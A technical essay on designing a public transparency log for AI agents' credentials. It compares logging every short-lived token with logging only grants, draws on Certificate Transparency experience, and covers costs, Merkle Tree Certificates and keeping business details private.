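The designers of a public log for agents must first decide what each entry should record. Logging the purchasing agent's 30-day grants would add about 12 entries a year, while logging its 15-minute tokens would add 52,560 a year for each supplier, because the agent renews them every ten minutes. A log can easily handle one agent's tokens, but the difference becomes large when many firms share the log.

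### The central estimate

Suppose one million agents work around the clock. Each uses one 15-minute token at a time, renews it every ten minutes, and receives a new grant every 30 days. The table is based on log entries of 1 kB each.

| | Log every token | Log only grants |
|---|---|---|
| Entries per day | 144 million | 33,333 |
| Entries per second | 1,667 | 0.4 |
| Data per day | 144 GB | 33 MB |
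| Entries after a year | 52.6 billion | 12.2 million |
| Data after a year | 52.6 TB | 12.2 GB |
| Hashes in an inclusion proof after a year | 36 | 24 |

The token log is 4,320 times as large, because 30 days contain 4,320 ten-minute periods.

The 1 kB figure is realistic for today's cryptography. Cloudflare says a web certificate can be smaller than 1 kB but would grow to about 4.6 kB with post-quantum keys and signatures, which are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. At 4.6 kB each, the agents' tokens would add 662 GB a day and their grants would add 153 MB a day.

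Other assumptions affect the volume more. If each agent needs a separate token for each of 20 suppliers, the token log gains 2.88 billion entries and 2.88 TB a day. If each agent needs only one token, which lasts an hour and is renewed every 40 minutes, the log gains only 36 million entries a day. The size of the grant log depends on how long grants last. If firms issued a new grant for every task, and each agent did 100 tasks a day, the log would gain 100 million grants a day and save very little.

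An inclusion proof, which shows that a particular entry is in the log, takes 1,152 bytes with 36 hashes and 768 bytes with 24. A supplier would hardly notice the 384-byte difference, so proof size is not the obstacle.

Storage, bandwidth and monitoring cost much more. A monitor has to read every entry, and reading 144 GB a day takes a steady 13 megabits per second, which an ordinary office connection can handle. Separate tokens for 20 suppliers would raise that to 267 megabits per second. The log's operator has to send that data to every monitor, so serving 50 monitors would take about 13 gigabits per second. Sending them the grant log instead would take only about 154 kilobits per second.

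### How this compares with certificate logs

The web's certificate authorities issued about 444,000 certificates an hour in June 2025, according to figures collected in *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The logs then held about 2.1 billion unexpired certificates. A million agents would produce six million tokens an hour, more than 13 times the web's rate.

Valsorda's *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* puts the largest six-month certificate log so far at 1.93 billion entries. The agents' token log would reach that size in 13 days, and their grant log would take about 159 years.

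Monitors have struggled to keep up even at the rate certificates are issued for the web. *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* (Stradling, April 2025) reported that the certificate search site crt.sh had fallen about 90 million entries behind on one log, whose operator limited how fast any one internet address could read. Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare replied that its monitor could read about 70 entries a second from one address but needed about 120 to keep up. Its backlog had reached 100 million entries. The monitoring company SSLMate avoided a backlog on that log only by rotating its requests among four addresses.

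A monitor limited to reading 70 entries a second would fall 138 million entries further behind on the agents' token log each day, but it could read a day's grants in eight minutes.

In the same discussion, Matt Palmer, who once ran a log, argued that certificate authorities will pay for logs that accept certificates quickly, because they can't issue without them, but have much less reason to pay for monitors to read the logs. He proposed that Chrome require every log to let a single address read entries at some multiple of the log's growth rate. The rules for an agent log should include this requirement from the start, since issuers of agent credentials would have the same incentives.

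Shorter certificates will make the web's logs grow faster, but estimates of the increase vary widely:

- Ristić (2025), in *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, expects the number of certificates at least to double by March 2029, when the 47-day limit takes effect.
- Cloudflare made a rough calculation that 47-day and six-day certificates together could increase logged entries 16 to 20 times.
- Benjamin and colleagues estimate 17 million certificates an hour if every certificate lasted seven days and sites renewed after three-quarters of that time. That would be about 38 times the 2025 rate.

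The estimates differ mainly in how many sites they assume will choose very short certificates. Most Let's Encrypt users still have 90-day certificates, so the lowest estimate looks safest for the next few years. The highest estimate shows the volume when a whole system moves to short lifetimes, as issuers of agents' credentials are now being advised to do.

### Splitting logs by expiry date

On the web, log operators first responded to growth by splitting each log by the expiry dates of its certificates. A log for the second half of 2025 accepts only certificates that expire between July and December of that year. Once they have all expired, the operator can close the log and eventually delete it. Let's Encrypt first gave each year its own database, then shortened the period to six months. Aas reports that each six-month database still reached 7 to 10 TB, and that a test log failed when it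 hit a 16 TiB limit in its database software.

This method would suit agents' tokens well, because they expire within minutes. The operator could start a new log every day. If it deleted each log 14 days after its tokens expired, it would need to store about 2.2 TB at a time instead of accumulating 52.6 TB over a year. That is within the 1 to 3 TB that Valsorda recommends for someone starting a certificate log.

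Deleting log entries doesn't reduce the number that monitors must read, and it means they must read each entry before it is deleted. A firm that discovered a fraudulent contract after three months would find that the log entry for the token had been deleted, and could recover it only if a monitor had kept a copy. A grant log would need only 12.2 GB a year, so its operator could keep everything for decades.

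### Serving the log as files

The second response was the static log design. In the older design, a monitor can request any range of entries, and the log's server looks them up in a database. Two monitors may request slightly different ranges, so the server can rarely reuse a result. When many monitors try to read the whole log, they can overload the database.

A static log divides the tree into files called tiles, each with 256 entries or hashes. A full tile never changes, so any web server can serve it and a content delivery network can cache it. A monitor downloads the tiles in order and checks the hashes itself. After a year, a client would need about five tiles of hashes, or 40 kB in total, to assemble an inclusion proof for the agents' token log. That is much more than the proof itself, but the same tiles can be used for many proofs.

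*The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (Valsorda, 2024) announced the design and the first software for it. Valsorda built the software so that a single server could handle 30 times the web's issuance rate at the time. Cloudflare's first version of a static log could add only 20 to 30 entries a second, but adding a layer that collects requests into batches raised that to more than 500. At that rate, the agents' tokens would need four logs running side by side.

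Ben Laurie, one of the designers of Certificate Transparency, liked the static design but warned that it moves some of the difficulty onto cloud storage. If many logs use the same cloud provider, one failure could stop them all. Matthew McPherrin of Let's Encrypt agreed that this was a concern, but pointed out that several operators already relied on the same provider. An agent log that suppliers consult before accepting orders would need at least two operators who don't share a provider.

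### What a log costs to run

Let's Encrypt gave cost as its first reason for closing its older logs. Aas put the annual cloud bill at "approaching seven figures" and mainly blamed the database, which needs powerful servers with fast disks and a lot of memory. Readers sometimes overloaded the logs, and limiting how fast they could read made it slower to detect bad certificates. Several times, important logs had also missed the 24-hour deadline for adding a certificate, and browsers can stop trusting a log that misses it.

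*Static Certificate Transparency*, by the certificate search service MerkleMap, disputes Let's Encrypt's cost figure. It calculates that storing 20 TB in Amazon's database service costs $27,600 a year at the published price. MerkleMap thinks the total, including powerful servers and several copies, should not exceed $200,000, or $20,000 on dedicated hardware. It says it keeps more than 18 billion certificates in one database for far less than Let's Encrypt's figure. It also points out that Amazon sponsors Let's Encrypt, and that static logs favour the kind of storage Amazon sells.

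Aas's article answers part of this. The bill covers more than storage, and Let's Encrypt was storing its data twice, in the database and in a cache in front of it. That still doesn't fully explain a bill near $1 million, which would be more than a fifth of the roughly $4.5 million that Let's Encrypt expected to spend in total in 2025. MerkleMap has an interest here too, since it would have to change its software to read static logs.

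The two sides disagree less about the minimum cost of a log. Valsorda reports running a static log for $10,000 a year, including hardware, data centre space and bandwidth. MerkleMap's figure for a database on dedicated hardware is of the same order of magnitude, so much of the dispute is about cloud prices. McPherrin, in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, expects Let's Encrypt's static logs to cost more than Valsorda's but far less than its older logs.

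Bandwidth is a large part of what remains. In June 2026, Valsorda's log sent 400 to 800 megabits per second, even though the static design reduces traffic by almost 80%. Fifty monitors reading the agents' token log would need about 670 megabits per second, which is within that range. Logging every token for a million agents is therefore feasible if each agent uses one token at a time. If each agent used 20 at a time, or if there were 20 million agents, the log would need a much larger service.

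### Merkle Tree Certificates

Certificate authorities now issue certificates and log them in separate steps. Merkle Tree Certificates combine the two. The authority keeps its own log, and being in that log is what makes a certificate valid. Benjamin and colleagues describe the process:

1. The authority checks a site's request as usual.
2. It adds an entry to its log with the site's name, the dates and a hash of the site's public key.
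3. Every few seconds, it signs the new state of the log, which covers all the entries in the latest batch.
4. It sends the new state to cosigners. These are outside services that check that the authority has only added entries, and then sign too. Some cosigners, called mirrors, also keep a full public copy.
5. The site receives a certificate that contains its details, an inclusion proof and the signatures.

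If an issuer batched its agents' tokens every two seconds, each batch would contain about 3,300 tokens, and each token would need a proof of 12 hashes, or 384 bytes. The issuer would sign 43,200 batches a day instead of 144 million individual tokens, although each batch needs more than one signature.

The main motive is the size of post-quantum signatures. One common type takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a signature in wide use today. If a browser downloads the log's approved hashes in the background, perhaps once an hour, a site can present a certificate with a 736-byte proof and no signatures. Most 15-minute tokens would expire before the next hourly update, so agents would need the larger version with signatures.

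The design also reduces the work of monitoring. Today a monitor often downloads the same certificate from several logs. With Merkle Tree Certificates, each entry is in only one log, so the monitor can read it once from any mirror. Entries are smaller because they contain no signatures and only a hash of the key. An authority can also remove old entries from the start of its log and keep just the hashes it needs for later proofs. But the number of new entries stays the same, so a monitor would still have to read 144 million a day for the agents' tokens.

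An authority could sign a version of its log that it never published, and a browser that trusted the authority's signature alone would accept the certificates in it. So Google's statement that one of these certificates cannot be issued without being included in a public tree is true only if browsers also require signatures from outside cosigners. Benjamin and colleagues therefore recommend that relying parties require signatures from a group of outside cosigners, which at least check that everyone sees the same log. Relying parties may also require mirrors, which give a stronger guarantee that monitors can read the entries but cost more to run and may slow down issuance.

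By late 2026, the largest organisations involved had committed to the design, but it was not yet in general use:

- The specification was still an IETF draft in the version that Benjamin and colleagues published on 24 May.
- Chrome has decided not to accept conventional post-quantum certificates in its main list of trusted authorities. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, announced a test programme in which certificates last at most seven or 47 days and need signatures from the authority and a mirror. Production use should begin in 2027.
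- Apple committed to the design in September, as reported by Ivezic (2026), in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*. Its rules include three cosignatures and a seven-day validity period.
- Cloudflare's *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) announced a new authority that will issue them.
- ISRG's *A Post-Quantum Future for Let's Encrypt* set a target of late 2026 for a test service and 2027 for one ready for production. In November, Let's Encrypt (2026) announced a contract worth more than €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to support the work until the end of 2027.

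Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* warns that certificate authorities will have to run two issuing systems. It predicts that private certificate systems will manage with conventional post-quantum certificates, because they don't use public logs and so need fewer signatures. The same reasoning applies to a firm that runs the only issuer for its agents. Merkle Tree Certificates would be more useful to a platform that issues credentials for thousands of customers and wants outsiders to be able to check them.

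### Four choices for an agent log

An agent log could hold every credential, only grants, a periodic digest of credentials, or the issuer's policy. The table assumes the million agents use 10,000 issuers, with 100 agents each.

| What the log holds | Entries per day | Misissuance that outsiders can't see | What the entries disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every credential | 144 million | None, if suppliers reject unlogged credentials | Suppliers, limits and hours of work |
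| Grants and their early endings | 33,000 to 67,000 | Credentials issued outside a grant or beyond its limits | Which firms use agents, for what, and when they stop one early |
| An hourly digest of credentials | 240,000 | Any individual credential | Almost nothing about the firm |
| The issuer's policy | About 333, if each issuer changes it monthly | Any individual credential | The issuer's rules |

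**Logging every credential** lets a monitor find a token that an impostor obtains in the firm's name. If the entries include limits and a clerk raises the limit to $5,000, every new token will show the wrong amount. Competitors can read the same entries, so they could see when the purchasing agent first received a token for a new supplier and when it stopped using an old one. If the agent requests tokens only when it has something to buy, they could also see roughly when it places orders. This choice suits credentials that identify an agent without describing its work, such as the certificates in the Agent Name Service.

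**Grants and their endings.** A grant that ends on schedule needs only one log entry, because that entry contains the end date. If the firm stops an agent early, the issuer adds a second entry, so each grant produces at most two. The firm can use the log to spot a grant it never approved or one with the wrong limit, but not a token that an attacker creates without a grant or a $50,000 token issued under a $500 grant. Competitors can learn from the entries that the firm has a purchasing agent and perhaps how much it may spend. An early ending also suggests that something went wrong.

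**A periodic digest.** Every hour, the issuer puts its new credentials in a private Merkle tree and publishes only the root, which commits it to that hour's record. A supplier that kept a suspicious token could later ask the issuer to prove that the token was in the tree. If the issuer couldn't, the supplier would have good evidence of a forgery or a false record.

But the firm can't search a digest for its own name, so it has to ask the issuer for a list of its credentials, and a dishonest issuer could leave one out. A digest therefore helps people investigate a suspicion, but it doesn't alert them to a problem. An hourly digest also comes too late for suppliers to check most 15-minute tokens before accepting them.

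The volume depends on the number of issuers. A single issuer serving all one million agents would publish 24 digests a day. With 10,000 issuers, the log would receive more than seven times as many digests as new grants.

The issuer publishes its policy in the log, including rules such as a maximum token lifetime of 15 minutes and a requirement for a manager's approval. Outsiders can then see if it raises the maximum to 24 hours. Suppliers can enforce some rules themselves, for example by rejecting any token that lasts longer than 15 minutes. But an impostor who deceives the issuer may satisfy every published rule, and an attacker who controls the issuer can ignore the rules that suppliers can't check. The entries reveal nothing about individual firms unless the issuer writes separate rules for each customer, but attackers may learn from them which requests receive the least scrutiny.

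### Requiring proof of a logged grant

Logging grants is the best starting point for most agents that deal with outside suppliers, but an attacker who controls the issuer could sign a token without logging a grant, and the firm's monitor would not detect it.

Suppliers can close the gap by demanding proof of a logged grant. Benjamin and colleagues set the same goal for web certificates: relying parties must reject any certificate that monitors cannot see. For the purchasing agent, the process could work as follows:

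1. The issuer logs the grant with the firm's name, the $500 limit, the end date and a fingerprint of the agent's public key.
2. The agent sends each supplier the grant and its inclusion proof with the first order. The supplier can store them until the grant ends.
3. The supplier checks that the proof leads to a log root signed by cosigners it trusts.
4. For every later order, the supplier checks that the token expires before the grant does and stays within its limits, and that the agent holds the key named in the grant.

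Because each grant names the agent's key, an attacker who takes over the issuer can sign tokens but can't use them with that grant without the agent's private key. To use a different key, the attacker has to log a new grant in the firm's name, where a monitor can find it. If grants did not name a key, the attacker could create any number of tokens under the genuine grant without adding a log entry.

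The proof shows that the log contains the grant, but not whether the firm has since ended it. When the firm ends a grant, an honest issuer stops renewing the agent's tokens, and the last one expires within 15 minutes. An attacker who controls the issuer and has the agent's key could keep issuing tokens until the grant's original end date. Suppliers can prevent this by checking the log for grants that ended early. The log grows by at most about 67 MB a day for a million agents, so even a small supplier could download all of it.

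Getting suppliers to demand the proof is harder. A few browser makers could impose logging on the whole web, but no comparable group controls what suppliers accept from agents. A large firm could put the requirement in its supplier contracts, and a platform that handles orders for many suppliers could enforce it for all of them. Until enough suppliers demand the proof, a log of grants will reveal honest issuers' mistakes and impostors who deceive those issuers, but an attacker who controls an issuer can avoid the log.

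### Keeping business details out of the log

The issuer could avoid showing a grant's limits to everyone by logging only a hash of the details. The agent could then give each supplier the details along with the proof, and the supplier would hash the details and check that the result matched the log entry.

A plain hash would not hide the $500 limit, because anyone could hash every whole-dollar amount up to $1 million in about a second and look for a match. The firm should add a long random value before hashing and share that value only with the issuer and suppliers that need to check the grant.

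The firm's monitor can still detect unauthorised grants. Benjamin and colleagues plan to log hashes of public keys, and expect monitors to treat any unfamiliar hash as a sign of an unauthorised certificate. The firm could keep a list of the hashes for grants it has approved and investigate any others logged under its name. It should calculate each hash from the manager's approval instead of copying it from the issuer. Otherwise, a clerk's $5,000 mistake would appear in both the log and the firm's list, and comparing them would not reveal it.

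The firm's name must stay searchable, so outsiders could still count its grants and see when each one began. A firm that finds this too revealing could log its grants privately and publish a digest, but an impostor's grant would then be much harder to find. Verifiable indexes, which are still under development, would let a firm look up its own entries and check that none were missing. Valsorda hopes they will reduce the number of monitors that have to read whole logs.

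For the purchasing agent, a sensible combination is to log the grant publicly with its limits hashed, keep a private record of every token, and publish an hourly digest of that record. If all million agents used one issuer, the public log would gain 24 digests a day on top of the 33,333 grants. The private record would still grow by 144 GB a day, but outside monitors wouldn't have to read it.
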